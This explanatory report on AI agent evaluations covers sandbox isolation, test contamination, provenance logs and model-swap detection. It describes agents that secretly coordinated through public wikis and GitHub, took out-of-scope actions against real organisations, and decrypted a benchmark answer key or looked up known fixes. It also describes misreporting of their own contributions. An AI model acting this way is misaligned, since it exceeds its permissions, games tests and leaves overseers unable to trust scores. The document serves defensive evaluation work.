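In September 2026 the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. The group had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on a German-language wiki that had been edited about 20 times in the previous decade. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. They were working on timed research tasks, usually with five questions in a row. After the first question, an agent had a long break in which it could search the web but did not yet know the next question. An agent further along could save the others a lot of work, and the agents used the wiki to ask for answers and pool results.

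OpenAI had apparently intended these agents to read the web without writing to it. They first wrote to the wiki on May 24. On June 16 their activity jumped and they began to message each other explicitly. The activity stopped abruptly on June 22. Internet addresses linked to OpenAI had first visited the wiki on June 21, and the researchers infer that OpenAI found the board and stepped in. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since acknowledged the incident. The researchers could see only the agents' posts, not their reasoning. They think different agents attacked Hugging Face.

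They are also unsure whether the tasks belonged to training or testing. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) refers to a timed test, while Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes models in training working on some sort of benchmark. If it was testing, the scores measured what the agents could do as a group. If it was training, there may be no published score to correct, but the agents may have earned rewards for answers they got from one another. A model trained that way could seek answers from other agents in every later evaluation.

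In either case, evaluators have to test whether a run can leave anything behind, even if its web access is labelled "read-only". Blocking the wiki would not have been enough, because researchers soon identified similar activity on at least 12 more websites, according to *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026). A list of approved sites is safer than a list of forbidden ones, which will always lag behind what agents find.

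### Internet access left open on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem even though its sandbox did not fail. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in July 2026 in which seven models tried to solve security challenges on two simulated networks. AISI gave the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that were outside the scope of the test and aimed at real people and organisations. AISI has found no resulting harm.

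Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These are not reliable rates for the two models, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and some runs influenced others.

One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It added instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. The law firm Steptoe notes that AISI's technical report calls the GitHub repository a shared "message board". Resetting the sandbox between runs would not have removed these messages, because they were on a public site. A list of approved sites might not have helped either, since many such lists for software work would include GitHub. AISI later worked with GitHub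 to remove what the agents had left.

AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access, which used to be the default for this kind of test. It is extending the finer network controls from its other evaluations to its simulated networks, and is introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run. AISI had judged open access an acceptable risk and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. A written justification for an open channel should therefore expire when a more capable model arrives, so that someone has to make the case again.

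### Checks on the design

No two runs should be able to write to the same service. Thousands of runs can share one recorded copy of the packages if none of them can change it. If a task needs a writable service, such as a database, the evaluator should give each run its own and delete it afterwards. The evaluator should test these restrictions by trying to write from inside a sandbox, because documentation may describe only the intended use. For example, OpenAI intended its package server only for installing software.

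Each run also needs its own credentials, which should expire when the run ends. OpenAI's agents built their first message board with a login that OpenAI had given to all of them. Separate logins help the evaluator trace an action to a particular run. They are not enough, however, since the agents built their second board after OpenAI had withdrawn the shared login.

Before using a task, the evaluator should show that the tested system could solve it by the intended route. In a bug-repair test, they can apply a known fix inside the sandbox, with the same channels closed and the same time limit as in the real runs, and check that the scorer accepts it. They should also check the prompt, because in several of AISI's runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without leaving the intended scope. AISI is adding checks that its tasks are correctly specified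 and solvable.

Keeping only tasks that somebody has already solved removes the hardest ones, so evaluators may fail to notice when a model overtakes human experts. They can partly avoid this by building tasks backwards, for example by planting a subtle bug whose fix they know. If they still want tasks with no known solution, they can run and report them separately and let the agent end its run by declaring a task impossible. Solvable tasks should reduce the pressure on agents to look for other routes but won't remove it. Some of AISI's agents went out of scope even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

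Random strings used as markers can show whether runs are isolated. The evaluator starts two trial runs, gives one agent a random string and asks it to leave the string wherever another run might find it. The agent in the other run searches for such strings without knowing what they look like. If it reports the right one, the two runs share a channel. The evaluator should repeat the test with parallel runs and with runs that start after the first has ended, because the agents in AISI's test used material from earlier runs. A stray marker can't help any agent pass, because it contains no answers. Each real run can also carry its own marker, so that the evaluator can search every transcript for markers from other runs.

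A clean result gives limited assurance. If 60 pairs of trial runs produce no match, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such pairs would produce one (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). Across tens of thousands of runs, a much lower rate could still be enough for a message board to form, since a single agent started the main one in July. The result also depends on how hard the trial agents search. Participation in the July incident rose with reasoning effort, so the trial agents should have at least the largest budget that any real run will have. OpenAI is adopting related measures, including tripwires and automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work.

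Finally, somebody needs the means to stop a run and a rule for when to do it. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of its security alert, but by then the out-of-scope activity had been going on for three days. In OpenAI's June case, staff saw the alert and traced it correctly but let the run continue. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, it expects the teams it pages to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is building tools that can halt every run of a given evaluation or type of agent. An evaluator should also stop runs at any sign that they are exchanging information. Whoever stops a run should save its files and record the time and the reason. Otherwise, someone examining the results later may not be able to tell a run that failed from one that staff stopped.

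### Communication that the rules allow

OpenAI thinks communication between agents can create risk but is not inherently a problem. It trains its frontier models to use a collaboration tool that lets an agent start a few subagents and exchange information with them. In July, agents with separate tasks communicated through a server that OpenAI had provided for another purpose. OpenAI believes this behaviour grew out of training with the official tool, where working with other agents helps.

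An evaluator testing a claim about a team of agents should provide an official communication tool, limit how many agents can use it and record what they send. Switching the tool off is not enough to support a claim about the model alone, because OpenAI found that agents in training improvised other channels even when the tool was off.

Better instructions can make models less likely to attack infrastructure outside the task. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that running ExploitGym with Codex's harness and system prompt could reduce this tendency to less than 1% of its previous level. But the score then describes the model in the Codex harness, not in a bare research harness.

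Evaluators should also repeat the isolation tests for each new version of a model. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the July incident, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly constant, but the more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply as training went on.

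## Keeping test answers out of reach

Contamination is the exposure of a tested system to test items or answers. It can happen before or during a run, and evaluators need different remedies for each. A sealed sandbox can stop a model from fetching an answer during a run, but it can't remove an answer the model has already learned.

### Contamination in training and during the run

Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, which may include a test's questions and answers. The model may then remember answers even in a sandbox with no connections. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% without tools on AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, and Anthropic warns that contamination may have inflated this score. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) also gives leakage into training data as one reason for dropping that popular coding test.

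The second kind, often called search-time contamination, happens when the tested system finds the answers during the run. CAISI points out that this can happen even if the test came out after the model did. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, somebody publishes a test with its answers in March, and an evaluator gives the model that test in April with web search switched on. The model didn't see the test in training, but it can look up the answers. Checking that the training data predates the test therefore rules out only the first kind.

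Training contamination can also be indirect, because developers often train one model on text that another model wrote. If the test was in Model A's training data and Model B is trained on A's solutions to similar problems, B may learn some of the test's answers even though B's developer never collected the test. The developer could search B's training data for the test questions and find nothing, because A reworded the material. It is unclear how much this raises scores. An evaluator can ask the developer which models supplied training data and use tasks that are newer than all of those models.

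### Answers on Hugging Face

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company that also evaluates models, tested three search agents from the company Perplexity. They used Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 expert-written questions, SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, and the science questions of GPQA. They logged the address of every page the agents retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if one of those pages was a copy of the test on Hugging Face.

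By this measure, about 3.4% of the HLE questions, about 1% of SimpleQA and 2–4% of GPQA were contaminated. In one HLE transcript, the agent worked out its own answer, compared it with the one on Hugging Face, and submitted the Hugging Face answer.

Contaminated questions might simply be easier than the rest, so Han and colleagues gave the agents the same questions again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. They don't say whether this is a relative drop or a drop in percentage points, but their chart shows differences in accuracy, so it is probably points. The effect on the whole HLE score is then

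0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5 percentage points.

If the drop was relative, the effect was even smaller. NIST cites the result as a fall of about 15% in the models' performance but doesn't mention that it applies only to the contaminated questions. A reader who took it as a fall in the whole score would overestimate the effect about thirtyfold.

Half a point could only change the order of models that were nearly tied. But Han and colleagues counted copies on just one website. When they limited the agents to pages from before each test's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell. So newer pages had been helping, although some may have contained legitimate information, and the filter relied on page dates, which are sometimes missing.

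The rate also depends on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. The 3% figure comes from three Perplexity agents in mid-2025 and may be far too low for an agent with better tools.

### Leaks in medical tests

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked beyond Hugging Face and checked whether the retrieved pages really contained the answers. They ran Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose every step is open to inspection, on 6,803 questions from six medical tests. They distinguished three types of contamination:

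- Benchmark metadata leakage, where the search results include an address linked to the test, such as a dataset page or a site with exam questions.
- Question-context leakage, where a retrieved page contains the question's wording or its source passage, but no answer.
- Explicit answer leakage, where a retrieved page contains both the question and the correct answer.

Only explicit answers helped consistently. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent's tentative answer was right 19% of the time before it found the leaked answer and 79% on the next turn. The first figure is low partly because turns without any answer count as wrong. The other two types had mixed effects. Metadata leakage is a very broad category that includes any GitHub address and any address containing a word like "test" or "question". It is still a useful warning, because explicit answers often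 turned up a few turns later.

The agent found explicit answers to 24% of the MedMCQA questions, but to under 1% of those in MedXpertQA, a test from 2025. Exam-preparation sites and forums have had longer to copy the older tests.

Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, but this figure is poorly supported. It comes from 149 HLE questions and appears to be the difference between the agent's score on all of them (24.8%) and its score on the 77 with no leakage of any type (20.8%). Those 77 may have been harder, and a score on so few questions has a margin of error of about 9 points. The detection method found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, and these can't have added more than 2 points. The same subtraction on MedMCQA would suggest that contamination lowered the score by 3 points, even though the agent had found a quarter of the answers.

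Leaving out only the questions with explicit answers is better. The MedMCQA score then falls from 87.3% to about 84.9%, which suggests it was inflated by 2.4 points. This estimate still assumes that the leaked questions were as hard as the others.

A high leakage rate does not always inflate scores much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. Yet it scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks can hardly have affected its score. On a test where Gemini scored poorly without search, the same leakage rate could have raised its score substantially.

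A specialised search tool doesn't solve the problem either. Valyu, an agent that searches curated sources, had no leaks on those 100 MedQA questions, but it had 65 or 78 on 100 questions from PubMedQA (Wang and colleagues give both figures). PubMedQA's developers wrote its questions from articles in the PubMed database, which Valyu can search, so the agent could find those articles.

### An agent that identified the test

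Encrypting the answers offers some protection, but Claude Opus 4.6 obtained BrowseComp answers even though they were encrypted. In March 2026 Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp scores after an improved detection method flagged 11 of the 1,266 problems in the model's multi-agent set-up. Nine of these were ordinary leaks, where the agents came across already published answers.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes the other two cases. After hundreds of failed searches, the model began to suspect that the question came from an AI benchmark. It worked through the benchmarks it knew of, identified BrowseComp and got the answer key. In one case it checked the answer with an ordinary search before submitting it, and in the other it submitted the answer directly.

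The model tried the same approach on 16 more problems and failed. In four cases it spent so much effort looking for the benchmark that it never gave a usable answer. The strategy may have lowered its score overall, although it was probably struggling with those questions anyway. Anthropic doesn't consider this a safety failure because nobody had restricted the model's searches. A written rule against looking for the test might have prevented the deliberate attempts, but probably not the nine accidental finds.

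The 11 flagged problems are 0.87% of the total. With a single agent, Anthropic flagged three, or 0.24%. A team probably finds more leaks because it searches more. Token use offers some support for this, since one of the team's runs used about 30 million tokens, while Anthropic's single agents had a limit of 10 million.

However, the numbers are small. If both set-ups were equally prone to such finds, chance would split 14 cases at least this unevenly about 6% of the time. The two counts also may not be comparable. Anthropic describes the three single-agent cases as additional to those its original method had caught, but doesn't say this of the 11 multi-agent cases, so the single-agent total may be higher than three. Even if the difference is real, the extra tokens could explain it, so a fair comparison needs equal total budgets and the same detection method.

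### Searches that leave a trace

In the same evaluation, Anthropic found that agents were unintentionally leaving clues for one another. Some commercial websites automatically create a permanent public page for each visitor's search, with the search terms in the page's address, and search engines list these pages. Agents with the same question tend to search for similar things, so later agents found the pages that earlier ones created. One of them correctly concluded that several AI agents had already worked on the same puzzle.

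These pages can show how an earlier agent broke down the question or which candidate answers it was considering, even when they don't contain the answer itself. That is help from another AI, even if the earlier agent was a copy of the tested model. Such pages may also make an agent suspect it is being tested. Nobody seems to have measured how much these pages affect scores.

These agents left traces just by searching, whereas OpenAI's agents chose to write on the German wiki. An evaluator who has checked that agents can't post anything may therefore still have this problem, and it grows with every run. Blocking individual addresses did not work well because new pages kept appearing. An evaluator can search for distinctive phrases from the questions before and after each round of testing to check whether traces are building up. Having the agents search a saved copy of the web is more reliable.

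Evaluators themselves can also spread a test's contents. Han and colleagues point out that anyone who publishes an agent's search logs may be publishing the test questions with them.

### Fixes from the future

Some tests have public answers because somebody has already solved the real problem. SWE-bench Verified uses bugs that the maintainers of open-source software have since fixed. When CAISI still ran this test with internet access, OpenAI's o3 looked up the fixes, sometimes by reading the latest code on GitHub and sometimes by installing the newest release and reading its source.

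CAISI found that o3 had passed 2 of 498 tasks this way and that the four other models had passed none. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, give the rate as at least 0.1% of the logs. This is an average over all five models, so it does not show that only o3 benefited, by up to 0.4 percentage points. Such passes are not evidence of how well o3 would do in real work, where nobody has written the fix yet.

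Taking the test offline closes this route, but the environment may still contain answers. On Cybench, the set of security puzzles, CAISI's agents found a solution accidentally left in a configuration file. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4 searched the git history and saw some later changes to the code, although CAISI found no case of it reading the actual fix. CAISI recommends deleting such files and histories. For tests based on real bugs, the evaluator should also provide only software releases from before the fix. A recorded copy of the package server makes this easy, and its lack of the newest packages is an advantage here.

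### What each remedy misses

| Remedy | Helps against training contamination? | Helps during the run? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | No | Partly | Copies on unlisted sites |
| Marker string | Partly | Very little | Copies without the string, and other models' outputs |
| Private or new items | Yes, until they leak | Yes, until they leak | Public sources that contain the answer |
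| Altered items | Partly | Partly | Methods that carry over from the original |
| Fixed document collection | No | Yes | Answers the model already knows |

Blocklists are easy to set up but need constant upkeep. For its HLE test of Opus 4.6, Anthropic blocked a list of sites in both the search tool and the page reader. It then had another model review every transcript for leaks, and people checked the ones it flagged. An improved version of this review later found three more cases. Blocking a large site such as GitHub also blocks documentation along with the answers. Han and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect filters, since one may catch what another misses.

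A **marker string**, often called a canary, is a unique random string that a test's developers put in every test file. It works differently from the markers that evaluators use to check whether runs are isolated. AI developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. This fails if somebody copies the questions without the string. Han and colleagues found people doing this with HLE and GPQA, in some cases by cutting the string out. The string also won't appear in text that a contaminated model writes, so it doesn't protect against indirect contamination.

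**Private items** stay out of training data and search results only as long as everyone with access keeps them private. HLE and GPQA were behind access controls on Hugging Face, but people with access uploaded open copies. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps some of the visual puzzles in its ARC-AGI test to itself and reports the results, so outsiders have to trust its scoring. As a compromise, CAISI suggests sharing solutions only with people who ask.

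Using a private test also exposes it a little. The questions pass through the systems of the company that runs the model, and if the model can search the web, parts of them reach search engines and other sites. Newly written questions avoid most of these problems the first time they are used. They are probably also the best protection against indirect contamination, because no earlier model can have seen them. But they are expensive, and if they turn out harder or easier than last year's, the evaluator can't tell how much of a change in scores comes from the model.

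**Altered items** take less work, but small changes offer little protection. In the medical tests, websites often listed the same answer options in a different order. This sometimes misled the agent in Wang and colleagues' study at first, but the agent could correct itself after one or two more turns. The evaluator should change a fact that the correct answer depends on. In a question about the dose of a drug, for instance, the evaluator could add that the patient has kidney disease. A model that still gives the original answer may have copied or remembered it, so the change also helps to detect contamination. An expert has to check the new answer. A model that has seen a worked solution to the original may still have an advantage, because the method is often the same.

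**A fixed document collection** lets an evaluator test how well an AI searches without using the live web. Chen, Ma and colleagues built one for BrowseComp in *BrowseComp-Plus*. They gave o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages that supported every part of the answer. Student annotators then spent over 400 hours checking and correcting the evidence. Chen and colleagues kept the 830 questions that passed and added misleading pages from related searches, for a total of 100,195 documents. To check that the evidence was enough to answer the questions, they gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents for each one, and it answered 93% correctly.

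Every model tested on BrowseComp-Plus searches the same documents, so the evaluator can also measure how much the search tool matters. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with a standard keyword search and 70.1% with a better search tool. BrowseComp-Plus covers only text and leaves out questions whose evidence was hard to find, so its scores can't be compared directly with BrowseComp scores.

A fixed collection also can't remove what a model learned in training. Without search, GPT-5 answered 26% of the questions correctly and o3 answered 20%, while none of the other eight models got above 8%. Chen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's two models may have been trained on BrowseComp. The two models may also have learned more obscure facts than the others. An evaluator could test this by writing new questions about the same documents and running the models without search. If GPT-5 still answered about a quarter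 correctly, memorising BrowseComp would not explain its score.

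## Recording which system did the work

An evaluator who has restricted the network and kept the answers out of reach still has to show which system produced each result. The rules may allow helpers, and a provider may send some requests to a different model. A provenance record should establish four things about a run:

- which model, and which version of it, answered each call
- what input the call contained
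- what output came back
- which parts of the final answer depend on that output.

The evaluator should log both the model name that the harness requested and the name that the service returned. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) makes the same distinction for software versions, separating the version requested from the version that actually ran. Some services return no name. *DatalogBench* (2026) stored the returned name for every direct call, but the vendors' command-line agents didn't report one, so the models behind those results are identified only by the requested name.

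A returned name is also weak evidence that nothing has changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) made 248,400 calls in three rounds between September 2025 and October 2026 and found that the behaviour behind an identifier had changed. The returned names didn't help explain the change, because the first round had not stored them and those in the later rounds always matched the request.

### A log at the gateway

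One good design sends every model call through a gateway, a server that the evaluator runs between the harness and the model providers. Only the gateway holds the providers' keys, and the sandbox has no other route to a model. Each subagent has its own login, so the gateway can tell which one made a call. For each call, the gateway does the following:

1. It records the time, the run, the caller and the requested model, and computes a digest of the input. A digest, or hash, is a short string calculated from a text. Changing even one letter of the text gives a different digest.
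2. It forwards the call to the provider.
3. It records the model name and response number that the provider returns, and computes a digest of the output.
4. It computes a digest of the whole entry together with the digest of the entry before. This links the entries into a chain.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, builds its log in this way with SHA-256, a standard digest. A program checks the log by recalculating the chain from the beginning and reporting the first entry that doesn't match. The gateway should also save the full texts, because a digest can confirm that a saved text is unchanged but can't reproduce it.

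Suppose Model M is repairing a bug and may consult one helper, Model H. This example uses three-digit numbers in place of real SHA-256 digests, which are usually written as 64 characters. The "contents" number stands for everything in the entry except the link. Multiplying the previous link by 7, adding the contents number and keeping the last three digits gives the new link. The first entry uses 500 as its previous link.

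| Entry | Time | Model | Input | Output | Contents | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11 | M | Bug report | Question for H | 412 | 912 |
| 2 | 10:02:40 | H | M's question | Suggested fix | 275 | 659 |
| 3 | 10:03:05 | M | H's suggested fix | Final patch | 638 | 251 |

The link of entry 2, for example, comes from 7 × 912 + 275 = 6,659.

Suppose someone edits entry 2 to name Model M instead of Model H, which changes its contents number to 281. The link should then be 665, but the log still has 659. If they correct that link too, entry 3 no longer fits, because 7 × 665 + 638 = 5,293, which gives a link of 293, and the log has 251. They would have to recalculate every later link, and the chain would then end in 293.

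The evaluator should therefore send the last link and the number of entries to somebody outside the team after each run. The number is needed because, as *BioFirewall* (2026) points out, a shortened chain is still valid. If somebody deletes entry 3 from the end of the chain, entries 1 and 2 still fit together.

The log also helps with the fourth item. If the gateway computes a separate digest for each message, the digest of H's suggestion appears in the output of entry 2 and again in the input of entry 3, which shows that model M received the suggestion before it wrote the patch. But M may have received the suggestion without using it. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) draws the same distinction for notes that agents retrieve from memory.

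The evaluator should keep the log where the tested system can't write to it, because a system that can edit the log can make it misleading.

### What an intact log can miss

An unbroken chain is evidence that nobody changed the entries, but some calls may never have been logged. In an invented example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, while the company's mail server shows four from the same account.

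A claim that a model worked alone is therefore easier to disprove than to support. One authentic entry for a call to another model disproves it. Supporting it requires evidence that no call could have bypassed the gateway. Without that evidence, Zhao would call the claim undecidable, and the run counts as affected because the evaluator can't rule out help from another model.

The harness's own transcript is not enough to establish which system did the work. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Records can also lose content by accident. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, the popular harness SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This and a similar fault affected 19 of 28 runs in one set.

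Dai and colleagues kept a second log, outside the harness, of the model calls, the programs that ran and the files that changed. They made a harness falsify its record in 28 runs. The harness's own chain of digests passed the check every time, but comparison with the outside log exposed all 28. In a later test, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, they found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Their tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the method still needs testing on long runs. They also retrieved the provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and every one matched the outside log. An evaluator who expects a dispute could arrange for the provider to keep such copies.

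### Checking that a service runs the model it names

The gateway can't record what happens inside the provider's systems, so it can miss a swapped model. This risk is greatest with resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that researchers had used in 187 papers. They tested 24 models across three of these services, and 11 failed a test that identifies a model from its answers. On the medical test MedQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's official interface and about 37% through the resellers. Buying access directly from the developer avoids swaps by resellers, but the developer may still switch models.

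**Comparing outputs.** Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a service's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model. In their main experiments they used 25 prompts and collected about ten answers to each from both sources, with up to 50 tokens per answer. For two answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which the tokens match. The test statistic is

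D = (average matches within the trusted answers) + (average matches within the service's answers) − 2 × (average matches between the two groups).

If these averages are 12, 13 and 9, then D = 12 + 13 − 18 = 7. If both groups came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal, so D would be close to zero. To judge whether 7 is large, the evaluator shuffles the answers between the groups many times and recalculates D each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value of at least 7, the test flags the service.

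With a 5% false-alarm rate, this test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model with a median probability of 77%. It almost always detected a swap to an unrelated model, but only about 75% of the time for some pairs within the Llama family. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services for Llama models and flagged 11. Those services had not necessarily swapped the model, because compression or different settings can also change the answers.

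The test is much weaker when a service substitutes another model only some of the time, as an automatic fallback does. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed a full model's answers with those of a compressed version. When the compressed version supplied 20% of the answers, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate.

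*API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) offers a more sensitive method for this case. It runs each answer through a trusted copy of the claimed model and measures how unlikely that copy was to produce the text. A provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the method adjusts for that shift and counts the answers that still stand out. With 200 requests and a 10% substitution rate, it detected the substitute at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test cases. It falsely flagged honest services in at most 6.9% of trials. Under similar conditions, an adapted version of the test by Gao and colleagues detected nothing once it was adjusted to tolerate honest differences in provider settings. But *API-TAIL* also failed completely in one test case, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

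**Recomputing a sample.** A language model gives every possible next token a score. Much of the software that runs these models adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A number called the seed determines the noise, so somebody with the same model, settings and seed can check the choice. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, run the finished text through a trusted copy and calculate for each token

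δ = (highest noisy score) − (noisy score of the token that the provider returned).

If the provider returned the token that the copy would have chosen, δ is zero. Small differences between computers cause occasional mismatches, so the checker averages δ over many tokens and compares the average with the range for honest services. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect, and for one model the differences between computers hid the smallest changes. An evaluator using this method has to save the seeds and exact inputs during the run.

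**Hardware attestation.** Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a digest of the software and model loaded there. The evaluator compares that digest with the expected one. Cai and colleagues found that protection reduced a small Llama model's tokens per second by about 15% with a single request and about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. The provider has to offer attestation, and somebody has to confirm which digest belongs to the named model. The evaluator also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and check that the protected program can't forward requests to another model, since the signature would still be valid if it did.

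Recomputation and *API-TAIL* need the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use them on closed models such as Claude or GPT. Evaluators can still send the same set of control prompts before, during and after an evaluation and compare the answers. This may reveal that the service changed, but not whether it was running the named model at the start. Evaluators also have to keep the settings the same. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test that flagged a different model in 78% of trials, but also flagged the same model in 61% of trials when only its reasoning effort had changed.

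### Dividing the credit within a team

The tested model's added contribution, which is the combined success rate minus that of the helpers alone, doesn't separate one helper's effect from another's. To measure what one helper contributes, the evaluator can remove it and run the same tasks again. If a team solves 62% of the tasks with helper A and 50% without it, removing A lowers the success rate by 12 percentage points.

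Part of that loss may come from having one fewer worker. The evaluator can check by replacing A with another copy of the tested model that has the same budget. If the team then solves 59%, having an extra worker accounts for 9 of the 12 points and A's own abilities account for the other 3. An evaluator would need far more than 100 tasks to distinguish a 3-point difference from chance.

Removing one helper at a time mismeasures their contributions when helpers duplicate each other. Suppose the lead model solves 20% of tasks alone, and 62% with helper A, with helper B or with both. Removing either helper leaves the score at 62%, so each gets zero credit, although together they add 42 points. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) demonstrates this problem with cloned agents. In a case without clones, removal gave two agents credits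 of 0 and 8, while a method that also accounted for how they worked together gave them 3 and 11.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, deals with duplicates by averaging the points each helper adds over every order in which the helpers could join. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) applies it to teams of language models. In the example, A adds 42 points if it joins first and none if it joins second, so its credit is 21 points, and so is B's. To calculate this exactly, the evaluator has to test every combination of helpers. There are four combinations for two helpers but 1,024 for ten, so for larger teams the evaluator needs to estimate credit from a random sample of orders.

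These methods measure a helper's average effect over many tasks. To estimate the effect of one message in a single run, the evaluator can restore the sandbox to the moment before the message arrived and continue from there many times, with and without the message. If Model M succeeds in 16 of 20 continuations with the message and 3 of 20 without it, the message probably mattered a lot. If M succeeds in 15 of 20 without the message, it would probably have solved the task anyway.

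### Who had the decisive idea

Even a complete log may not show which model had the idea that solved the task. Suppose Model M asks, "Could this be a time-zone error?" and Model H replies, "Yes, on line 40." H found the line, but M had already suggested the cause. Or H might suggest five possible causes, and M might test them all to find the right one. Removing H could lower the success rate in both cases, but the drop wouldn't show which model had done the harder part.

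Asking another AI to read the log isn't a reliable way to tell which system did the work. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) gave two AI judges 285 records of agents' runs and asked them to find the step with the decisive error. GPT-4.1 chose the right step in 61% of the records, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 59%. Finding a decisive idea is probably harder, because an idea may develop over several steps.

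The agents' own accounts also need checking. In *ASPIRE* (2026), agents built mathematical models from data and wrote a record of how they did it. The parameter types were correct in all 30 records, but in nine the stated origin of the model's structure didn't match the log. Some agents credited an analysis they had run only afterwards. If the prompt asks an agent to list what each subagent contributed, the evaluator should compare the list with the gateway's log. It is usually better to report which calls took place and how much removing a helper changed the score than to name one model as the author of an idea.

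### Writing style and watermarks

When there is no log, the text may offer clues about which system wrote it. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked several models to name the source of stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by 34 AI models. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

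A test with a 2% error rate would still produce many false alarms if unpermitted help is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs came from another company's model. The test would flag nearly all of those 10, but it would also flag about 20 of the other 990, so only about a third of the flagged outputs would have come from the other company's model.

The test is much worse at other distinctions. For the other eight companies in the study, even the best detector, Claude Fable 5.2, was right only 35% of the time. The three best detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, perhaps because Moonshot had trained the model on Claude's outputs. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. Evaluators therefore can't tell from style whether Fable 5 or its fallback, Opus 4.8, answered a question.

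Editing makes attribution harder. In a separate test of whether a human or an AI had written the prose, Fable 5.2 was right about all the purely human texts and 96.5% of the purely AI ones, but only 81% of the human texts that an AI had rewritten or polished. Some of these edits changed only about 2% of the words. If the tested model rewrites a helper's solution in its own words, the style will suggest that the tested model did the work, even though the helper did.

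Short answers are even harder to attribute. The documents in the human-or-AI test averaged about 750 words, but many evaluations end in a number or a few lines of code. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) tested texts of 300 tokens and found that similarity between models of the same family was a bigger source of error than model size or the type of text.

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider deliberately adds to a model's text. In one common method, the software slightly favours a secret half of the possible tokens at each step. Ordinary text contains about 50% favoured tokens, and watermarked text might contain 70%. A detector could flag a text only if its count of favoured tokens is more than four standard deviations above the count expected in ordinary text, which keeps false alarms below about 1 in 10,000. Under a simple model that treats each token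 as independent, this detector would catch about 96% of watermarked texts with 200 tokens, but only about 12% if an editor replaced half of the tokens. It would catch about 1% of unedited answers with 25 tokens.

A watermark is also poor evidence of which model wrote a text. Cai and colleagues note that a provider may use the same watermark for several models. The watermark could then identify the company but not the specific model. If the provider doesn't use watermarks, or keeps its detector private, an outside evaluator learns nothing from this test.

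## Detecting help that was not permitted

A log of model calls is only useful if someone examines it, and a large evaluation can produce thousands of long transcripts. Evaluators therefore need to pick out suspicious runs and estimate how many runs with unpermitted help they have missed, a problem exam boards have faced for much longer.

### Evidence from human exams

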